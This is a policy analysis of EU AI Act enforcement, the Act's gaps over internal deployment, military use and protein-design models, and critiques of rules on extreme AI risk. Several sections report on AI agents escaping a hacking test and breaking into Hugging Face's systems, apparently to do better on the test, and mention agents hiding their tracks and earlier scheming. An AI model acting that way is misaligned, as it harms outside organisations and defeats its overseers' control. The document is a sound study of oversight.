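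These are sensible questions, and the AI Office also sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. Virkkunen told the Polish reporters that models have become so advanced that evaluating them takes time and great expertise. Her public descriptions do not include the hardest question, how a company decides that a remaining risk is acceptable. The letters may have included it anyway, since Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

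The Commission did not necessarily suspect the providers that received a request. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. The letters were also the mildest formal step available, and Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request first gets another one, and risks a fine only if it fails to answer the second.

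### What followed by December 2026

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the AI Office was analysing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had sent them further questions the previous Friday, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The new questions were about incidents that summer in which the two companies' models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe.

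The AI Office probably sent its detailed questions about the incidents on 6 November, although other reports date them to October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke that story on 14 October, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) repeats Euronews' claim that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But the subjects Virkkunen named in October were security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same three as in August, so she was probably confirming publicly who had received the August letters. If the detailed questions did come in November, the AI Office took about three months from the start of its powers to ask formally about the incidents.

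Virkkunen's other remarks in Lisbon are the most useful evidence so far of how well the regime works. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the law requires. She also said that the Commission did not have the overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

A defender can fairly say that the reporting duty worked, at least in part, and that without the Act the Commission would have had no right to the details. But the Code's deadlines start only when the company notices that something has happened. An agent that hides its tracks, or a company that monitors its tests badly, could therefore delay a report indefinitely without anyone missing a deadline. This is a particular problem for loss of control, where the developer may notice the worst cases last.

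The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* on KultureGeek, a small French technology site. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

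After four months, the Commission had not announced a breach, a fine or an order against either company. This is little evidence of whether it will act, since no regulator could properly complete the steps required before a fine in a few weeks. The companies' replies are modest evidence in the Act's favour, because they show that large American developers will answer a European regulator's formal questions. An order to withdraw a profitable model would be a much harder test of their compliance, and the Commission has not issued one.

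The timing is more worrying than the lack of fines. Several months is fast for a competition case, but it would be very slow if a model were helping somebody build a weapon or copying itself onto other computers. The Commission could presumably move faster in an emergency, but nothing in its first four months shows how much faster.

### Staff, experts and informants

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers began, according to the parliamentary reply that Pisonero Hernández reports. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit in late July. The figures may differ because they come from different dates or count different posts. With about ten companies in the most advanced group, either figure means roughly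 four people per company.

Four people can read a company's reports and ask good questions about them, but they would struggle to test each new model themselves, particularly if testing takes as much time and expertise as Virkkunen says. The Office therefore relies heavily on outsiders. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. It also has the scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began. Punto Informatico reports that the panel includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and that Virkkunen convened it on 9 October to discuss the summer's incidents.

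Besides advising the Commission when asked, the panel can submit a reasoned request for the Commission to demand information from a provider under Article 91, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. This gives people outside the Commission a way to start an inquiry that officials might prefer to avoid, for instance because of trade tensions with the United States. But the panel's sixty experts cannot replace permanent staff who follow the same company from one model to the next.

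The Office has also opened three channels for outside information. Anyone can complain about AI systems it supervises. Businesses that build on another company's model can report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. People who work with providers can use a secure whistleblower tool.

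The whistleblower tool probably matters most for catastrophic risk, since an app developer is unlikely to know how a laboratory tested whether its model could help with pathogens. An engineer who saw colleagues skip a test could tell the Office directly, and the Office could then ask for the records. This would help when a company hides a problem, but much less in the cases Virkkunen described in Lisbon, where nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing.

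## The case that the AI Act misses the most dangerous stages and actors

Good enforcement can't help where the Act does not apply, and critics worry about three such areas. These are developers' internal use of models that nobody outside the company has seen, defence ministries' use of AI, and specialised biology software. Some critics attribute these gaps to the kind of law the Commission chose to write in 2021.

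### The product-safety pattern

Product safety law suits products like lawnmowers. The manufacturer decides what the machine is for, checks that it is safe for that use and sells it, and it changes little afterwards. The philosopher Federico Faroldi argues that because the AI Act follows this pattern, it is largely inapplicable to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Such a system would have no single intended purpose, and its developer might keep it rather than sell it.

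Defenders of the Act can reply to the point about purpose that the EU added separate rules for general-purpose models because the 2021 draft handled them badly, and that those rules apply whatever the provider intends a model for. The point about the sale is harder to answer, because a model provider's duties still depend on "placing on the market".

AI agents pose a further problem for the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act only works well if a system has clear limits when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and everyone knows who is responsible for what. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost, but a later version did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more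 than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A regulator who had seen only the results from Anthropic's offices would not have expected this behaviour.

Gardhouse and colleagues are less critical of the rules that matter most for catastrophe. They think the Act itself does little to address people misusing agents, but that the Code of Practice requires extensive misuse prevention and cybersecurity. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to the four risk tiers, which were never the Act's main defence against extreme risks.

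The legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the problem is the term "systemic risk" itself. In his account, lawmakers did not know what dangers these models would bring, so they wrote a category that leaves the question open. He calls this institutionalising uncertainty. The compute threshold and the standard for high-impact capabilities are both based on past models. Neither identifies the danger, and the companies that create the risk then help to define it.

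Carey also gives an example of how a rule can outlast the science behind it. The EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, which was good advice at the time. Scientists later questioned it, because catching only the large fish left a genetically poorer stock. A regulator could make the same mistake with AI by enforcing an outdated measure of danger.

Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, thinks the Act settles too much, whereas Carey thinks it settles too little. In her view, the drafters fixed their categories too early and treated a contested idea as settled. She also objects that they located systemic risk in the model's technical properties and neglected the institutions and settings in which people use it. Both critics have a point, since the Act's categories are rigid but rather loosely defined. Khutsishvili would prefer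 regular revision, but the Act already allows some, because the Commission can move the threshold and the Code can change without a new law.

Carey was writing about drafts of the Code. The final version names four risks and requires measurable danger levels for each, which removes some of the vagueness. Each company writes its own levels, however, which supports his complaint about delegation. But any law about a disaster that has not happened yet will have this problem to some extent, and Carey himself wants regulation. Treaty negotiators would face it too, unless they banned training above a certain size.

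Carey also points out that a company has few duties if its app counts as minimal risk, even when the model inside the app has systemic risk. The July 2026 amendment narrowed this practical gap for companies that make both the app and the model, because the AI Office now supervises both. The gap remains for companies that build apps on another company's model. Carey warns that closing it by putting heavier duties on these app makers could overburden small firms.

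### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model long before releasing it, or never release it at all. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that in early 2026 the best models inside companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones (cited in Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*).

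AI research is the internal use that worries people most. A developer can have an unreleased model write code, run experiments and help train its successor, which can then do the same job faster. Progress might become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it, and a hidden fault in one model could pass into the next. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has called letting AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk". In May 2026, Pistillo thought that full automation of this research was not yet feasible, but that models were completing longer and harder parts of it. Developers can do all of this work without selling a model, so a law that applies only from the point of sale may take effect too late.

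California's law on frontier models, SB 53, explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The AI Act has no such explicit requirement, so lawyers have to work out from its definitions whether it covers internal use.

Article 2(1) covers a provider that places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, but it covers the provider of a general-purpose model only if the provider places the model on the market. Pistillo finds it fairly easy to bring internal *systems* under this wording, because Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supply "for own use in the Union". He finds two other provisions that could cover them. Article 2(1)(b) covers anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority, which could include an American developer's staff in Dublin. Article 2(1)(c) covers companies outside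 the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. That could happen if the Dublin staff worked with research results that an internal system had produced in California.

This achieves less than it seems to because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones, and a coding agent for a company's own researchers would not normally be high-risk. The duties aimed at catastrophe apply to *models*, so the main question is whether a model that its developer has kept in-house can count as being on the market.

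The Act's wording gives developers good arguments that it does not cover models they have not placed on the market. For models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model. Recital 97 repeats both points and adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

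The same recital also contains the best argument on the other side. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. Pistillo builds on this in three steps:

1. A bare model can do little research. It needs tools, computing power and access to the company's code, and adding these makes it part of an AI system.
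2. When staff in the EU start to use that system, the company has put it into service for its own use.
3. Under recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as being on the market, and the duties for models apply.

Pistillo finds this more persuasive than his other argument, that "placing on the market" already covers internal use. Article 3(10) refers to supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The Commission's general guide to product rules takes commercial activity to mean a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation law expressly includes use in a trader's own business. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also support this reading, since they list using a model for "internal processes" as an example of placing it on the market.

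That example is the closest thing to an official answer, but it does not settle the matter, because the guidelines are not binding and the example has to be consistent with the recital's exemption for purely internal processes. Pistillo himself doubts that the natural meaning of "placing on the market" is this broad. If it were, placing a system on the market would differ little from putting it into service.

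He also argues that if internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them were exempt, the Act would cover a company's weaker in-house tools but not its most capable ones. This is a good reason to prefer the broader reading, although a court might accept that odd result as what lawmakers wrote.

Much depends on whether research on the next model is a purely internal process. A developer could argue that it can serve its current customers without that research. The Commission could reply that the company needs the research to have new products to sell. The Commission's argument seems stronger when the developer is commercial, but both arguments rely on a recital, and recitals can't override the articles.

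Article 2(6), one of the Act's two exclusions for research, exempts systems and models specifically developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. On Pistillo's narrow reading, a model would not qualify if it also answered customers' questions or if the company's legal department also used it. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which gets no such exemption, but the Act defines neither term.

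To fill the gap, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. It treats research as product-oriented if the aim is to develop a product or scale up production. By analogy, training a deliberately flawed model in a laboratory to study how deception arises would be scientific, while finding ways to use a company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

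Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. EU privacy law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Research that begins as pure science can also end up in a product. There may also be a loophole. Article 2(6) refers to systems *or* models, so a company could build a research-only system around a general-purpose model and argue that the exemption applies to the system.

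Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work *on* a model, not work done *with* it. Training a model would therefore fall outside the Act, but the exclusion would end when staff put the finished system to use. He leaves open exactly which steps count as development, which might include planning, the main training run and later safety training.

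Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, because the Act does not answer it expressly and leaves the key terms undefined. He prefers a reading that makes the provisions consistent with one another, in which the Act covers internal use once a system is in service, unless the system's only purpose is scientific research.

Even if the Court of Justice accepted that reading, some models would remain outside the Act. Suppose a Californian company lets only its Californian staff use a new model, and nobody in Europe receives the model or its output. None of Pistillo's routes would bring that model under the Act. The Act would arguably apply if the company gave its Dublin office access, so a developer could avoid the duties by keeping the model away from its European staff.

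The Code of Practice partly addresses this problem for companies that sign it. They must deal with systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development before release. Their model reports must describe how they have used the model to develop other models, and how they plan to use AI to develop it further over the next six months. But the AI Office receives this report only when the model reaches the market. That leaves a fairly small gap for a commercial model that goes on sale a couple of months after staff start using it, but a much larger one for a model that the company never intends to sell. Not every developer has signed the Code, and Meta had not done so by late July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

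### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. An AI system that selects targets or plans cyberattacks for a ministry could therefore be extremely dangerous and still fall outside the Act.

The exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells the same system to the public and to a ministry still has duties for the public version. A military system also comes back under the Act if a civilian agency takes it over. Since companies develop most of the leading models for ordinary customers, the AI Office will usually see some version of them. But it has no right to inspect the ministry's version on a classified network, where officials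 might have removed the safeguards or connected the model to weapons.

Defenders of the exclusion have a good constitutional argument. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so the drafters could not simply have given the AI Office authority over it. Recital 24 adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. This supports complementing the Act with a treaty, particularly to address the risk that states fight over AI. However, the one existing treaty, the Council of Europe's convention, doesn't help because it also excludes national defence. Governments that excluded defence from both texts might be reluctant to include it in a new treaty.

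### Biological models without language

ESM3 is an AI model for designing proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, it predicts the rest. This could help researchers develop vaccines and treatments, but also help someone who wanted to cause harm. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and argues that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

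This is weak evidence that ESM3 is dangerous. Qureshi and colleagues say their ratings are subjective and that no experiment has validated them. Their seven steps also simplify practical obstacles such as getting materials and a laboratory. They acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. But the legal gap could matter even if ESM3 is harmless, because a more capable successor might fall into it too.

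The gap arises because only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act. The definition requires "significant generality" but does not explain whether a model can be general within biology alone. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, should count as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. The Commission's guidelines suggest the opposite. Their criteria are more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training compute and an ability to generate language, and they give a model of weather or other physical systems as an example of what does not qualify. ESM3 generates proteins, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it.

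They also state that even the smallest version passes the compute test, with 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is almost certainly a mistake. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the small pieces of data that a model learns from). With the paper's figure of 771 billion tokens, one pass through the data would take

6 × (1.4 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (7.71 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

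The paper's figure is a much better fit for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If the figure refers to that version, the smallest version probably fails the compute test as well as the language test. The smallest version is also the only one that anyone can download. The developer offers the larger ones only through an API with safety filters.

The Commission could deal with this without a new law. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that it interpret "generality" more broadly and then designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b), which allows designation below the compute threshold. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of data to consider, so lawmakers probably had such models in mind. The paper also recommends revising the guidelines, which the Commission can do on its own.

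The law compares a model's capabilities or impact with those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a company could still reasonably contest designation on the grounds that its protein-design model is nothing like them. An amendment covering systemic risk from models that aren't general-purpose would be harder to challenge but would take much longer. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, but these would not stop someone already in the EU.

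### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models, agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems, apparently to do better on the test. Stan described it as the first documented case of an autonomous agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

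The duties for models already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. OpenAI could object to a fine based only on what happened in July, on the grounds that the article on fines was not yet in force. The Commission could more easily fine the company for a failure that continued into August or for a misleading answer to its questions.

Which duties applied depends partly on the model. Stan reports that the agents used two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, as its flagship status suggests, all four duties in Article 55 applied to it. One of these duties includes adversarial testing, and the test that went wrong looks very much like an example. It would be strange if the Act required a company to run such tests but not to run them safely.

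The duties are much less certain to apply to an unreleased model. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the Act, and Article 3(63) may mean the model does not yet legally count as a general-purpose model. The Commission can make little use of Pistillo's argument about internal systems, because engineers testing a model have not necessarily put it into service.

The Commission could try to rely on an exception in Article 2(8), since, as Hardwareluxx notes, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but the Act defines this kind of testing as a temporary trial to gather data and check compliance, and OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face.

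The Commission official's broader theory is that a model comes under the Act once it escapes and affects the EU market. That would be a sensible rule, but it is hard to find in the wording of Article 2. According to Punto Informatico, the theory could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

The duty to report incidents was also disputed. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament as its rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai. On 31 July, however, Commission officials had said that OpenAI and Anthropic both informed them privately before the incidents became public, as reported in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic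 after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Both accounts could be true. Benifei sits in Parliament, and the Commission may not have passed on what it knew. In their published remarks, the officials also do not say how long before publication they heard. The timing matters because OpenAI has signed the Code, and the closest category in it, a serious cybersecurity breach, has a five-day deadline. The public record does not show whether OpenAI met it. Virkkunen later admitted that the Commission learned of some cases from the press, which suggests that the private briefings were incomplete.

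The Commission's first public response was cautious, and officials said only that they were in contact with both companies and would see whether they needed to follow up formally. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, had already called Europe's response "silent". Before the Commission's powers began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to ask it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

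The AI Office then sent its requests for information and, by November, detailed questions about the incidents. Virkkunen also raised the incidents with the scientific panel in October, when she mentioned similar losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, Article 91 allows the Commission to demand information needed to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. By asking about a test under Article 91, the Commission would imply that those duties might apply to the test, but this would still be far from finding a breach.

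If the Commission brings a case, its safest argument would be that OpenAI failed to assess and contain the risks of a model it had already released. The Commission could win on that ground without the Court deciding whether the Act covers internal deployment. A developer that kept its most capable model in-house would then still be unsure of its duties.

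## The case against building rules around extreme risk

Lawyers who disagree about whether the Act covers internal deployment mostly agree that preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate aim of the Act. Other critics doubt that a law or treaty should centre on catastrophe at all. Some think the risk is tiny. Others think it is real, or don't rule it out, but believe that such laws and treaties handle it badly or cost too much.

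Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks the risk is tiny. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (2026), an interview with Yascha Mounk, he put the risk of human extinction through AI on a par with that of an alien landing and blamed science fiction for the fear. He said this after the Hugging Face break-in, and he has argued that AI may already be close to general intelligence. His comparison is only an assertion, though. He also counts biological warfare among the real existential risks, so even on his view it could be worth making developers check whether their models would help someone build a biological weapon, but a ban on superintelligence would make no sense.

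### Fundamental rights and the Code's risk list

Fundamental-rights critics mainly object that a focus on speculative dangers draws attention away from harms people already suffer, such as discrimination and sexual abuse images. Their best example is the negotiation of the Code of Practice.

From the first draft, the Code sorted risks into two groups, and companies had to assess those in the first. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that the third draft, in March 2025, changed the second group's label from "additional" to "optional". The same draft moved fundamental rights from the first group to the second. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the drafters reasoned that a developer can't know all the uses of its model, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for rights violations.

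That reasoning works fairly well for recruitment software, because the firm that makes it chooses the task and can test it on real job applications. It works less well for abuse images, because a developer can train its model to refuse requests for them, whichever app the requests come through. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Virkkunen, complained that the draft had also made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary.

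The critics also had a legal argument. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights and recital 110 mentions discrimination and privacy. It accused the drafters of reading the Act too narrowly by counting only risks that high-impact capabilities cause. Another letter to the commissioner, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), distinguished between whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class and which risks its provider must then assess, two questions the drafters had conflated. Once a model is in the class, the letter argued, its provider must assess any systemic risk it poses, including risks to rights, without a further test of severity. The letter drew an analogy with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

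The analogy is weaker than it looks because the Digital Services Act lists its systemic risks without defining the term, whereas the AI Act's definition requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The drafters therefore had some basis in the text for their narrow reading, even if the recital supports a broader one.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the definition isn't a good one because a risk can threaten a whole system without coming from the most advanced models. Suppose a popular model marks down CVs with foreign-sounding names. An applicant can try elsewhere if one employer uses it, but has few alternatives if most employers do. An older, weaker model could cause this harm just as easily, so on the narrow reading the harm isn't systemic. Hacker and colleagues note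 that researchers in finance, where the term "systemic risk" comes from, focus more on how failures spread between institutions than on the properties of any one institution.

Still, moving discrimination onto the Code's main list might not have satisfied the critics. Under the Code, each company defines levels of risk and explains which it finds acceptable, and it would be very odd for a company to publish an acceptable level of racial discrimination. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, argues that rights don't fit this method, since an act either violates a right or it doesn't. Risk assessment also looks at society as a whole, so a large benefit to many people can hide a severe injustice to a few.

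The final Code left fundamental rights off its list of four specified risks, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Benifei, the Act's former rapporteur, welcomed the Code's provisions on rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He and other members of the European Parliament also alleged that the Commission had allowed late cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk assessment. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights group WITNESS, called the result a significant step but criticised closed-door talks with industry. If companies shaped the text in private, their wish for fewer duties may explain the shorter list better than fear of extinction does.

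Evidence from the rest of the Act is mixed. The July 2026 amendment delayed duties for recruitment software but not for systemic risk, which looks like the displacement the critics describe. But missing technical standards explain much of that delay, and the same amendment banned "nudifier" apps, so lawmakers acted on a present harm while keeping the rules on extreme risks.

### Regulating a technology instead of its uses

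Ebers makes a different complaint about the tier for general-purpose models in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper for which he received support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe. He argues that the tier contradicts the Act's own logic. A risk-based law regulates applications and places heavier burdens on the more dangerous ones. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but nobody can estimate either for a model that might grade essays in one product and plan chemical syntheses in another. The definition of systemic risk is based on the effect on the market or on society and doesn't require a probability.

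Ebers also distinguishes risk, which people can quantify, from uncertainty, which they can't. Suppose serious estimates of the chance of some disaster run from one in ten to one in a million. The expected harm varies by a factor of 100,000, so almost any burden on developers could look trivial or absurd, depending on the estimate used. He thinks a proportionate law should weigh benefits as well. EU rules on medical devices let a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, but the AI Act has no clear equivalent.

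He gives three reasons to distrust the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. First, danger also depends on a model's design, the quality of its training and where people use it. Second, models trained with less compute can be just as risky. Third, he says, citing the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, that France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below the threshold. The third reason is awkward for the Act's defenders, but it suggests that the threshold should be lower, not that it should be removed. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold partly answers the first two.

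Ebers is right that the tier regulates a technology rather than its uses. The EU did this deliberately, because its use-based draft of 2021 had handled general-purpose models badly. Laws treat some other dangerous things the same way. Most countries, for example, control explosives whatever the buyer says they are for. The comparison holds only if the most capable models are dangerous in themselves, so the dispute depends more on evidence about capabilities than on legal consistency.

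Ebers's complaint that providers have no guidance is also out of date, because he wrote before the Code existed. The Code names four risks, and signatories must estimate both their likelihood and severity, though those estimates may be poor. Ebers thought that guidelines, codes and standards could repair the Act, and he never wanted to scrap it.

### Innovation and European capacity

Critics of over-regulation think the Act will leave Europe poorer and less able to build AI of its own. GIS Reports' *The AI Act* argues that compliance raises costs and delays launches, which helps firms in countries with looser rules get ahead. Small companies are hurt most because they can't spread the cost over many customers. The report's best case is that the Act has no effect, but in the scenario it considers most likely, large providers raise prices or sell limited versions in the EU, while start-ups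 leave the market. It considers a complete withdrawal of providers unlikely because the EU market is too big.

These predictions rest on general economic reasoning and the EU's earlier digital laws, not on measured costs. GIS Reports also wrongly places general-purpose models in the high-risk tier. The error matters because the heaviest burdens on small firms come from the rules for high-risk uses, while the duties on systemic risk fall on the makers of the most advanced models. The AI Office wrote to about ten of these makers. If Ebers is right about the lobbying, the threshold was meant to spare the two European start-ups. They could still cross it as they train larger models, so the objection may grow stronger with time.

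Fundamental-rights groups accuse the EU of caring too much about extreme risk. A 2024 article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, attacks the Act just as fiercely but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that the law does little about catastrophe and focuses instead on bias in tasks such as sorting CVs, which existing discrimination law should cover. It calls special scrutiny for developers of the most advanced models the Act's "most reasonable and well-targeted provision". It favours a narrow law on catastrophic risks, with other rules left until people understand the technology better.

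The magazine also argues that the Act could make Europe less safe if it delays new models there, because hospitals and banks might get AI tools for defence later than attackers elsewhere get tools for attack. That could happen, and it is a good reason to keep the rules quick to comply with. But the Act doesn't make companies wait for approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so most of any delay would come from their own testing or their caution about the law.

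### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed case against restricting who may build AI. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm without preventing any.

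Much of the evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" concerns how slowly people adopt technology. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings and workflows. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis used, as one of its inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. It looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

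None of this offers much protection against an attacker. In *Do humans know when to stop?*, Nageswaran (2026) reports an argument by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times that AI becomes dangerous well before it becomes useful, because a hacker who breaks into half of all targets is a serious threat, while an employee who got half of all tasks wrong would soon lose the job. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They write that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

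They propose building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. To guard against cyberattacks, they would pay people to report flaws and help schools, hospitals and power grids test their defences. They point out that automated tools have searched software for flaws at a superhuman scale for years, and that defenders benefited because they could use the tools too.

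Their argument also counts against treaties. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and they expect rivals to match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would have to restrict open models and then approve each release, with more controls at every step. (Other opponents of a halt fear that it would aid authoritarian rule.)

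The speed of imitation is a stronger argument against rules on who may have an existing capability than against a halt. A treaty that stopped everyone from building a more capable model would leave followers with nothing new to copy. The treaty would fail if one country carried on in secret, but the speed of imitation doesn't determine whether compliance can be verified.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts less against the AI Act than against an international ban. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoer and bypasses normal government. The Act does the first two, but it went through three years of ordinary lawmaking and lets companies release models without permission, so it is fairly mild on their scale. They also support transparency and auditing. They would find an international ban enforced for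 decades much harder to accept. They admit that resilience is also politically difficult, because it needs many agencies to cooperate and the American federal government is bad at this.

### Their revision after the 2026 incidents

The Hugging Face break-in tested their view, stated in 2025, that risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it. In Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the break-in a turning point and the first cyberattack that AI had conceived as well as carried out. Models had schemed before, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* noted that researchers had caught the earlier examples in controlled tests.

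In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. These concessions strengthen the case for a law that covers models before release, where the AI Act is weakest.

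They kept the framework. The agents drew attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, which fits their prediction that dangers will grow gradually and give people time to react. They say known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, though these methods will need heavy investment to keep up with more capable agents. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies run themselves. Both proposals fit a law like the AI Act reasonably well and don't require a treaty.

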